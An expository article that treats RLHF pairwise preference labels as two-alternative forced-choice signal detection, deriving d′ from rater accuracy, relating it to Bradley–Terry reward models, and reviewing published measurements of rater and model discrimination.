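# Pairwise preference labels analyzed as two-alternative forced-choice signal detection

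## Why treat a preference label as a forced choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the choice is recorded as a pairwise preference label. Experimental psychologists have used the same kind of task since the nineteenth century, mostly with lights, sounds and weights. In this task, called two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), an observer is given two stimuli, one of them the target, and has to pick one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to calculate from a series of these choices how well the observer can tell the two apart. Applied to preference labels, the theory should give a measure of how well raters tell good responses from bad, separate from habits such as favoring whichever response comes first.

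### Collecting labels and training a reward model

Before raters compare its answers, a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate demonstrations of good answers. It still has to learn qualities such as tone and safety, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* are hard to capture in one correct response. It is often easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL's answer was "Jacob Zuma", which was wrong. GPT-4's answer correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. GPT-4's answer won, but it was also about thirty words longer and much more polite, so the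 label alone doesn't show why it won.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, collects several examples of the screens that raters see. Early work at Anthropic showed a conversation with two candidate replies and asked for a preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one reply to strongly for the other. Because the number of points was even, raters had no neutral option. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allows a tie, and so does a five-point scale. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep a chosen response and a rejected one. "Chosen" marks only the better of the two responses, even if both are right or both are wrong.

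Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which can score any response. They typically build it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. The reward model scores both responses in each labeled pair, and training adjusts its parameters so that the chosen response scores higher. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters judge only a small sample of what that model will ever write, and the reward model's scores replace their judgment for the rest, so a flaw in the labels can affect many responses that no rater saw.

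### The yes/no task

Signal detection theory is easiest to follow with one stimulus at a time. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* begins with someone out on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. In the theory, the listener combines all the clues into a single number that represents the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be higher when someone is approaching, but it also varies between otherwise similar nights because the fog and the responses of the listener's nervous system vary. Over many such nights, the values form two bell curves, one for "somebody there" (the signal) and one for "nobody there" (the noise). The curves overlap and, in the standard version, have the same width.

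Because of the overlap, no rule gets every case right. The listener can only settle on a threshold, also known as a criterion, and answer yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. A yes when somebody is there is a hit. A yes to an empty street is a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations of the noise. It follows from two observed rates:

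d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Landy gives an example with 60 signal trials and 60 noise trials. The observer has 47 hits (a rate of 0.783) and 21 false alarms (0.35), so d′ is 0.784 + 0.385, or 1.17. The threshold is 0.385 standard deviations above the center of the noise curve, below the halfway point between the curves at 0.585, so this observer leans slightly toward answering yes. Of the 120 answers, 86 are right, or 72%. If the same observer required stronger evidence and moved the threshold up to 1.5, hits would fall to 37%, false alarms to 7% and accuracy to 65%, but d′ would not change.

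Expectations and stakes both move the threshold. An airport baggage screener has reason to say yes on weak evidence, since a miss could put a bomb on a plane, but the rarity of bombs is a reason to require stronger evidence. Landy reports that when experimenters change the odds or the payoffs, people typically shift the threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

Raters sometimes face a yes/no task too. Lambert shows the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that the Allen Institute for AI attaches to single responses in its demos. The evidence here is the rater's impression of quality. A thumbs-up for a good response is a hit, and a thumbs-up for a bad one is a false alarm. The rater's approval threshold is how good a response has to seem before the rater accepts it. A lenient rater sets it low and accepts more responses, both good and bad.

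### From one response to two

In a forced-choice task the observer gets two noisy measurements, one for each stimulus, and knows that exactly one of the stimuli contains the signal. The sensible rule is to pick the larger measurement. Neither has to clear a bar, so the approval threshold drops out of the task. The parts of the experiment line up with the parts of a labeling task like this:

| Forced-choice experiment | Pairwise labeling |
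|---|---|
| Trial | One prompt with two responses |
| Target | The better response |
| Interval or location of the target | Position of the better response on the screen |
| Observer | Rater |
| Observer's pick | Preference label |
| Lean toward one interval | Position bias |

Psychologists often prefer forced choice to the yes/no task because it has a reputation for being free of bias, since observers can't favor "yes" when it isn't one of the answers. Landy adds that observers do often favor one of the two intervals. For a rater, the position criterion measures this bias as the difference in evidence at which the pick switches from one side of the screen to the other. It is zero when there is no position bias. Forced choice also compares two noisy measurements, whereas the yes/no task uses only one, so converting accuracy to d′ involves a factor of √2.

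Preference labeling differs most from a laboratory forced-choice task in how the target is defined. In the laboratory, the experimenter places the target and knows where it is. In a labeling task, a reference standard, such as an answer key, a planted error, or an expert verdict, has to determine which response counts as better. A standard is easy to supply for the South African question. But Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. That question has no answer key, and developers use preferences largely for such cases. A rater's discrimination on the goldfish pair is undefined until somebody supplies a standard. Once somebody does, d′ measures how well the rater tracks that standard, even if the standard is poor. A smaller difficulty is that a rater who may answer "about the same" is not making a forced choice.

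### The noisy comparison inside a reward model

RLHF already contains a model of this kind. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a perceived value which varies around a mean along a normal curve, and that the option with the higher value on the occasion wins:

P(1 beats 2) = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

The function Φ is z in reverse and turns standard deviations back into a proportion. This is the unbiased forced-choice observer again, with μ₁ − μ₂ as the gap in quality as it appears to the rater and the two σ's as the noise on each response. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 puts a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

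P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The log-odds of preferring the first option are then r₁ − r₂, the difference between the scores. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents the two formulas as alternative assumptions for a reward model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) uses them in acoustics to describe judgments of qualities such as loudness and distortion.

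Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, and a reward model scores it 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5. The gap of 2 implies a probability of 0.88 for the rater's choice and a loss of 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13, and training would push the scores hard toward the opposite order. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress.

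The logistic formula also includes noise, though less visibly than Thurstone's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. A gap in reward is therefore measured in units of noise, much as d′ is. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", and some recent work keeps the normal curve instead. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a paper on matching users with language models, adopts the normal curve because it follows from normally distributed utilities and gives usable estimates of uncertainty. The two curves differ mainly in their tails.

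The noise in a preference label may come from one rater's inconsistency or from disagreement between raters. Signal detection theory attributes it to a single observer, who might choose differently on seeing the same pair again. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption in RLHF as a random draw from a population, so a probability of 0.7 can mean that seven people in ten prefer an answer, each of them quite certain. With only one label per pair, we can't distinguish raters who waver from raters who firmly disagree with each other. Noise may also come from carelessness, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who follows Bradley–Terry on some pairs and labels the rest at random.

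The larger difference is that ordinary reward modeling has no reference standard. Training fits the scores to whatever the raters chose. If raters like long answers for their length, long answers get high scores, and the reward model may predict the raters' choices very well. A signal detection analysis adds a reference standard, a separate verdict on which response is better. Without one, nobody can call part of the raters' behavior a bias.

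### What a single percentage hides

Given a reference standard, the obvious way to summarize a rater's performance is proportion correct, the share of pairs in which the rater chose the better response. This can hide differences in how well raters tell better responses from worse ones, which d′ measures. Suppose raters A and B both score 76% on a batch where the better response comes first half the time. A scores 76% in either position, while B scores 98% when the better response comes first and 54% when it comes second. By the standard forced-choice formula, d′ is about 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B. B is better at telling the responses apart but favors whichever comes first, a bias that is probably easier to correct than poor judgment.

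Style bias, a preference for some feature beyond what it adds to quality, distorts accuracy less predictably. If the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one without reading either scores 80%. The same rater scores 50% on a batch where length and quality are unrelated, and less than 50% on a batch full of padded wrong answers. If the better response appears equally often in each position, position bias alone cannot push a rater with any discrimination below 50%. Besides length, Lambert also names formatting, agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and the opening words of a response as sources of style bias. Shuffling the order of responses keeps position bias from favoring one model over another, but it does not reduce style bias, because a response has the same style in either position.

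A win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's responses beat another's, is even harder to interpret because it involves no reference standard. In Thurstone's formula, it depends on the gap in quality divided by the noise. A 60% win rate could reflect a modest gap and attentive raters, or a wide gap and careless ones. If the winning model merely writes longer answers, there may be no gap in quality.

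Several 2026 studies of language models have dealt with the yes/no version of this problem. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29 and an accuracy of 80.0%, while GPT-5.2 had a lower d′ of 2.40 but a higher accuracy of 88.9%. Llama was better at telling its refusals from its compliances, but it predicted refusal far too readily, so accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order for discrimination. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool, although gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples.

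Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied a task closer to a rater's. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of checking steps, and the accounts varied in how elaborate they were. With the most elaborate account, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and the models rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The rise in d′ probably means little, because the models caught practically every error throughout and d′ is hard to estimate at the ceiling. The fall in accuracy came from a shift in the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern across 13 models. System prompts changed the models' readiness to refuse much more than their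 ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Language models that grade responses also differ in leniency, even at similar accuracy, according to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026).

Discrimination and the threshold do not always change independently. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, expected temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, to affect only the threshold, but over 168,000 trials it changed discrimination too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and often found discrimination below zero, meaning that the evidence behind the answers ranked the texts in reverse. No threshold can produce that result. A human rater who mistakes confident errors for expertise could show the same reversal on preference pairs. Nobody seems to have run the full forced-choice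 analysis on human preference labels yet, although many of the percentages it needs have been published.

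## How does a share of correct choices become d′?

Suppose a rater picked the better response in 75% of pairs. Converting that percentage to d′ requires a model of how the rater makes each choice. In the simplest model, the rater has no position bias, forms a noisy impression of each response, and picks the one that seems better. Errors occur only when noise reverses the true order.

### Comparing two noisy impressions

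Let the impressions of worse responses average 0 and those of better responses average d′. Each impression is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1, which just sets the unit of measurement. The model also assumes the two impressions vary independently, so overrating one response doesn't make the rater more likely to overrate the other.

The rater chooses correctly when the impression of the better response minus the impression of the worse one is above zero. This difference also follows a normal curve, with a mean of d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add even when we subtract one from the other, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Zero therefore lies d′/√2 standard deviations below the mean, and the share of correct choices is the area under the curve above zero.

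Φ(k) is the share of a normal curve below a point k standard deviations above the mean. Since the curve is symmetric, the same share lies above a point k standard deviations below the mean. So

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Applying z, the reverse of Φ, to both sides and multiplying by √2 gives

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

When 75% of choices are correct, z is 0.674 and d′ is 0.95. The food industry uses the same formula for taste tests, as Christensen (2023) explains in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*. A taster who has to pick the sweeter of two drinks faces much the same task as a rater who has to pick the more helpful of two answers.

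A d′ of 1 divided by √2 is 0.707, and about 76% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, give the same figure for an observer with no bias toward either interval. The table converts other percentages, and its last column gives the log-odds, the scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses.

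| Proportion correct | z | d′ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 65% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 76% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.33 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 3.29 | 4.60 |

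Above 50% correct, the same gain in accuracy adds more to d′ when the starting accuracy is higher. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 to d′, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.62. A training program that raises the accuracy of weak and strong raters by ten points each therefore improves the strong raters' discrimination more.

When fewer than 50% of choices are correct, d′ is negative. At 40% correct, it is −0.36. Christensen's R package sensR reports zero instead, on the reasoning that a taster who can't tell two drinks apart will guess and do no worse than chance. With preference labels, reporting zero would hide a rater who consistently prefers confident errors, so it is better to keep the negative value.

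A 75% share of correct choices could also mean that half of the raters always know the answer and the other half always guess. Christensen shows how to calculate the share of raters who know, but calls the all-or-nothing assumption almost always unreasonable. The d′ model lets every rater be somewhat unsure, and more so on close pairs.

### Forced-choice accuracy and the ROC curve

The same percentage also has a meaning for raters who judge one response at a time. If we plot such a rater's hit rate against their false-alarm rate for every possible approval threshold, from the strictest to the most lenient, we get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. The area under it is 0.5 for a rater who can't discriminate at all and 1 for a perfect one.

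According to the area theorem, this area equals the proportion of forced choices the rater would get right, given the same impressions and no position bias. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips. Each strip corresponds to one threshold, c, and runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot.

- The width of the strip is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of bad responses whose evidence falls below c.
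- The height is the small rise in the hit rate as the threshold drops past c, which is the share of good responses whose evidence lies right at c.
- Width times height is therefore the probability that a good response lands at c and an independently drawn bad one falls below it.

Adding up the strips over all values of c gives

area = ∫ P(bad < c) f(c) dc = P(bad < good) = proportion correct

where f is the density curve for good responses. Nothing in the proof requires normal curves. A rater who is right on 75% of pairs has an area of 0.75 whatever the shape of the noise, whereas the step from 75% to a d′ of 0.95 does depend on the normal curve. Someone who distrusts that assumption can report the area and stop there.

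The theorem also explains why forced choice looks easier. Landy's yes/no observer, with a d′ of 1.17, answered 72% of trials correctly. By the formula above, the same observer should get about 80% right in forced choice. In the yes/no task, the best threshold is midway between the two curves, d′/2 from each center, so the highest possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), compared with Φ(d′/√2) in forced choice. Forced-choice accuracy is higher because each trial supplies two measurements instead of one, even though the observer's discrimination is the same in both tasks.

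### Two conventions for d′

Published values of d′ from forced-choice tasks follow one of two conventions. The first, used so far, measures the gap between better and worse responses in units of the noise on a single response. The second treats the whole pair as one stimulus and applies the yes/no formula, counting a choice of the second response as a hit when that response is better and as a false alarm when the first is better. For an unbiased rater with 76% correct, the hit rate is 0.76 and the false-alarm rate is 0.24, so d′ under this convention is 0.706 + 0.706, or 1.41.

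In Landy's notation, the forced-choice d′ is √2 times the yes/no d′. He derives this from a plot with the impression of the first response on one axis and the impression of the second on the other. If d′ is the yes/no value, pairs center on (d′, 0) when the better response comes first and on (0, d′) when it comes second. The distance between those points is √2 × d′.

Both conventions are valid, but mixing them creates a spurious difference of 41%. Langley (2006) explains in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* that dividing the larger value by √2 puts both tasks on one scale, but also notes that people's performance does not always follow the √2 relation.

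ASTM (2020), a standards organization, also uses a common scale in E2262, its procedure for converting results from several kinds of taste test to d′. When a paper doesn't name its convention, readers can usually infer it from the accuracy reported alongside d′. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a d′ of 1.0 under the first convention and 1.41 under the second. Every d′ from here on is per single response.

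Both versions of the calculation above assume an unbiased rater. If a rater favors one position, the pooled percentage underestimates d′, and correcting the estimate requires measuring accuracy separately for each position.

### Reward gaps and d′

A Bradley–Terry reward model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of wins divided by the share of losses. Lambert's textbook gives each response a positive strength and sets the odds that one response beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. The reward is the logarithm of the strength, so the difference between two rewards is the log-odds. Statisticians call this the logit scale and the normal-curve version the probit scale. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* treats both as generalized linear models, which differ here only in the curve that turns a gap into a probability.

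The ratio of log-odds to d′ rises with the share of correct choices, from 1.13 near 50% to 1.15 at 75%, 1.21 at 90% and 1.40 at 99%. We therefore have to convert a reward gap to a win probability first, and then to d′. The reward gap of 2 between the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers, for example, implies a win probability of 88%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.67.

The choice of curve hardly matters for a single percentage, since either can reproduce it exactly, but the curves make different predictions when gaps add up. Suppose response A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90.0% of the time, and Thurstone's model with equal noise predicts 91.1%. Telling those apart reliably would take around 7,000 comparisons of A with C. If C also beats a fourth response, D, 75% of the time, the predictions for A against D are 96.4% and 97.8%, so the share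 of comparisons D is expected to win differs by more than a third. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* avoids the choice by using a neural network to learn the distribution of rewards.

A better reason to prefer d′ comes from tasks with more than two options. The softmax rule extends Bradley–Terry to these tasks by giving each option a share of the choices in proportion to its strength. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* confirms through simulation and proof that softmax and signal detection can mimic each other very closely. In a set of memory tasks, however, the softmax parameter changed with the number of options, while d′ stayed stable.

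A rater with a d′ of 1 picks the better of two responses 76% of the time. If the rater also has to consider two more responses, both as weak as the worse one, signal detection theory predicts 55% correct, while softmax, fitted to the same 76%, predicts 51%. If the result from memory tasks also holds for reading, d′ is the safer scale for comparing raters who choose between two responses with raters who pick the best of four.

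### The error on an estimate

Suppose the 75% came from 300 correct choices in 400 pairs. The standard error of the proportion is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or 0.022. To get the standard error of d′, we multiply this by the rate at which d′ rises with accuracy, which is √2 divided by the height of the normal curve at z. At 75% that height is 0.318 and the rate is 4.45, so the standard error of d′ is about 0.10. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 0.77 to 1.14.

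A second rater who scored 80% on another 400 pairs would have a d′ of 1.19, which is 0.24 higher than the first rater's. The standard error of that difference is 0.14, so it could be due to chance. The first rater would have to label about 1,400 pairs to narrow the interval around their d′ to ±0.1.

Christensen points out that symmetric intervals calculated for the proportion and for d′ can also disagree, so that one includes chance performance and the other excludes it. His remedy is to calculate a suitable interval for the proportion and convert both ends to d′, or to use a likelihood-based interval, which is the same on either scale. The choice of interval matters much more near the ceiling than for 300 correct out of 400, where the score interval, a standard one for proportions, converts to 0.76 to 1.14. For a rater with 49 of 50 pairs correct, d′ is 2.90. The symmetric interval runs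 from 1.77 to 4.04, while the exact binomial interval converts to 1.76 to 4.65.

Pairs also take longer to read than single responses. Lesmes and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes/no tasks gave estimates of detection thresholds with only 25–50% of the variability of forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. Those experiments measured the faintest stimulus people could detect, where forced-choice estimates vary more because guessing already gives 50% correct. For a fixed gap in quality, the two methods are much closer in precision. At a d′ of 0.95, an unbiased rater who judged the 800 responses one at a time would produce a standard error of 0.092, compared with 0.096 for the 400 pairs, so using pairs does not save reading time, at least under the textbook assumptions.

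### Perfect scores

If a rater gets every pair right, the formula gives an infinite d′, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a trial to the correct count and half to the errors. Landy describes two versions of this correction for yes/no data. One corrects only the row with the problem. The other always corrects every cell, and Hautus recommended it in 1995 as less biased.

The d′ that the repair gives depends mostly on the size of the batch. A perfect score on 50 pairs becomes 50.5 out of 51, for a d′ of 3.30, while a perfect score on 400 pairs gives 4.28. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that estimates of d′ are biased upward or downward depending on the sample size, the true value and the rule for handling undefined cases. The standard confidence interval was still quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition.

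For a perfect score, reporting a lower bound is more honest than reporting a corrected estimate. The exact 95% interval starts at the accuracy at which a rater would get every choice right only 2.5% of the time. For 50 out of 50 that is 92.9%, or a d′ of 2.08, and for 400 out of 400 it is 99.1%, or a d′ of 3.34. In both cases, d′ has no upper limit. We would learn more about such a rater from harder pairs than from more easy ones.

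### How many judgments does a small margin need?

Close comparisons need the most labels. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied the number of votes needed to show that people prefer one model to another. The margin, δ, is the win rate minus one half. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes is roughly

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

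A 55% win rate has a margin of 0.05 and needs about 1,051 votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, the site now called Arena, and to MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. Among 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.321, which needs only 26 votes. But six of those pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which needs about 506 votes. Three of 15 MT-Bench pairs were that close, with a median of 0.037, which needs about 1,878. Converted to d′ (computed here), the medians for close pairs are 0.26 for Arena and 0.13 for MT-Bench. Neither dataset's win rates involve a reference standard, so these values measure the gap voters see between models, not how well the voters discriminate.

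Other kinds of output gave similar results. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images, 14% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before voting, 41% of model pairs had margins that small. Both shares are rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, and with ten votes the margin has a standard error of about 0.16.

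The required numbers of votes are also best cases, because Lee dropped ties, which made up a median of 21% of votes between closely matched Arena models, and assumed that votes were independent. If all the votes shared a correlation of just 0.0001, the required 1,051 votes would rise to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the shared part of the error never averages out. Lee found no sign of correlation within prompts on Arena, but this is weak evidence of independence because almost every prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models, and the check did not cover votes by the same person. Correlation within raters is a bigger concern for RLHF data, since paid raters often label hundreds of pairs each.

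Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no scheme for allocating votes does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to how common they are. Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. The median margin on MT-Bench was 0.285, lower than on Arena.

The same arithmetic applies to a rater tested against a reference standard. When d′ is small, showing that the rater beats chance takes about 33 / d′² pairs, which is roughly 130 pairs for a d′ of 0.5 and more than 800 for a d′ of 0.2. A screening test of 50 pairs has a 90% probability of detecting better-than-chance performance only if the rater's true accuracy is about 73% or higher, so many raters with real but modest discrimination would fail it.

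## How accurate are raters, and against what standard?

d′ measures only how well a rater tracks the reference standard, so a published accuracy means little unless we know where that standard came from. Few studies measure how often human raters are right, and more report how often raters agree with each other, which is easier to measure but harder to interpret. None of the studies below reports a forced-choice d′, so we compute each one from their percentages.

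### What the common standards measure

| Reference standard | What d′ then measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Recognizing the truth | Exists only for questions with one right answer |
| Planted error | Noticing that kind of error | Tells us little about other differences in quality |
| Responses built to known quality levels | Sensitivity to whatever the builder changed | The builder may have changed more than quality |
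| Expert verdict | Matching expert taste | Experts disagree with each other |
| Majority vote | Conformity | Shared mistakes count as correct |

Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4o's answers to 116 school math problems it had got wrong with the official answers. Two of the official answers turned out to be wrong. A perfect rater would therefore score 98.3% on these pairs, which gives a d′ of about 3.0 instead of the true value of infinity. These errors have little effect on the d′ of a rater who scores 75%.

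An experimenter can plant an error by changing a name or date in a sound response, and then knows which version is worse without having to settle everything else about the topic. The resulting d′ measures how well raters notice wrong names and dates, and a rater who scores well could still miss a bad argument.

Expert verdicts are available for any kind of response, but their errors distort the measurement more. Suppose an expert picks the worse response in 16% of pairs, independently of the rater's mistakes. A perfect rater would then score 84%, for a d′ of 1.41. With preferences, it may not make sense to call the expert right at all. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that expert checks, the industry's usual form of quality control, work poorly on preference data because annotators can legitimately differ from the expert. It proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves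 instead. This removes the expert's taste from the measurement, but a rater who reliably prefers confident errors would still pass.

Comparing a rater with a majority that includes their own vote inflates their measured accuracy. If three people flip coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, which converts to a d′ of 0.95 for pure noise. The rater's own vote therefore has to be left out of the majority. Even then, the pairs may have no correct answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed on only 56.0% of pairs. A majority vote on those pairs shows only which argument more raters preferred.

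### Lawyers comparing drafts of known quality

The most useful recent data come from law. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 US lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them drafts for 30 realistic tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a first client interview. The researchers built in the quality differences themselves instead of using case outcomes as the standard, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at three levels ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each document at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

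For each task in the comparison half of the study, a lawyer saw one draft from each level and judged all three pairs. Over 1,530 choices, the lawyers picked the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time (95% interval 62.2% to 71.5%). That gives a d′ of 0.62 (range 0.44 to 0.80).

The figure of 0.62 depends on the quality gap between the drafts as well as on the lawyers. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of creating the quality levels. With some of them, a language model picked out the intended better draft up to 90% of the time, but they chose a method on which GPT-5.4 managed only 67–69% between neighboring levels, to avoid a test that everybody would pass. The same lawyers would have had a higher d′ with wider gaps, as the data show on a small scale. Twelve lawyers later returned for a follow-up that reused 300 of their original pairs. In their original judgments of those pairs,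 they had picked the excellent draft over the good one 64.2% of the time (d′ = 0.51) and over the intermediate one 74.4% of the time (d′ = 0.93). The second d′ is nearly double the first, as Thurstone's model predicts if the three levels are about evenly spaced.

Accuracy also fell with seniority:

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Higher level chosen | d′ (computed here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 0.94 |
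| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 0.92 |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 0.64 |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 0.69 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 0.50 |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 0.20 |

The groups are small, and the most senior lawyers made roughly 240 choices between them, too few to rule out chance. If the trend is real, senior lawyers may read less carefully, or they may have a different idea of a good draft from the one in the prompt. The better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a partner who likes short memos would score lower. In the follow-up, where the lengths were reversed, the lawyers chose the excellent draft less than half the time. Accuracy against a constructed standard can't show whether a rater discriminates poorly or reasonably disagrees with the person who constructed it.

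The same lawyers scored single drafts on other tasks, using checklists written by legal experts. The draft from the higher level got the higher score in 54.2% of pairs, with ties counted as half. By the area theorem, this share should equal forced-choice accuracy if the lawyers formed the same impressions either way. A share of 54.2% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.15, so the checklists evidently changed what the lawyers responded to. The two drafts got identical points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single checklist item. Scoring one draft took a median of 4.7 minutes, while comparing two took 1.9. The lawyers clearly didn't read at the same pace in both tasks, so the textbook assumptions under which pairs save no reading time don't hold here. They may have taken shortcuts when comparing, since choices that took at least the median time were right 70.8% of the time and faster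 ones 64.9%.

### Planted errors and other known answers

Findeis and colleagues also tested annotators with planted errors. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then changed one to three facts in one answer and fixed any obvious mistakes in the other. The answers were close in style because the same model wrote both. In one pair, for example, the answers differed on whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight stories, which is correct, or nine. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. When they preferred one answer, it was the more accurate one 76.8% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.04. The 95% interval for d′ is about 0.8 to 1.3 if we treat all their choices as independent.

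However, the raters called 18% of the pairs a tie. Leaving ties out overstates their accuracy, since they probably chose a tie when they noticed no difference. If they had been forced to guess on those pairs and got half right, accuracy would have been 72.0% and d′ 0.82. People often do slightly better than chance when forced to guess, so the true values probably lie between these and the ones calculated without ties.

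Ties matter even more in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Eight people compared final answers from two versions of an assistant, and a language model scored the same answers for correctness. The people called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. They agreed with the automatic score on 41 of the other 57, or 71.9%, for a d′ of 0.82. Splitting the ties evenly lowers accuracy to 63.0% and d′ to 0.47. The study used these figures to check the automatic score against people, whereas here the score is the standard for measuring people's accuracy. The counts don't show whether the people or the score was wrong in the 16 disagreements.

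*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) cites a mean human score of 75% on comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with Anthropic's own judgments as the standard. Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on the same set. It was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

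| Study | Reference standard | Correct, ties left out | d′ | d′, ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Constructed quality | 66.9% | 0.62 | No ties |
| Findeis and colleagues | Planted factual errors | 76.8% | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* | Automatic correctness score | 71.9% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Developer's verdict | 75% | 0.95 | Not reported |

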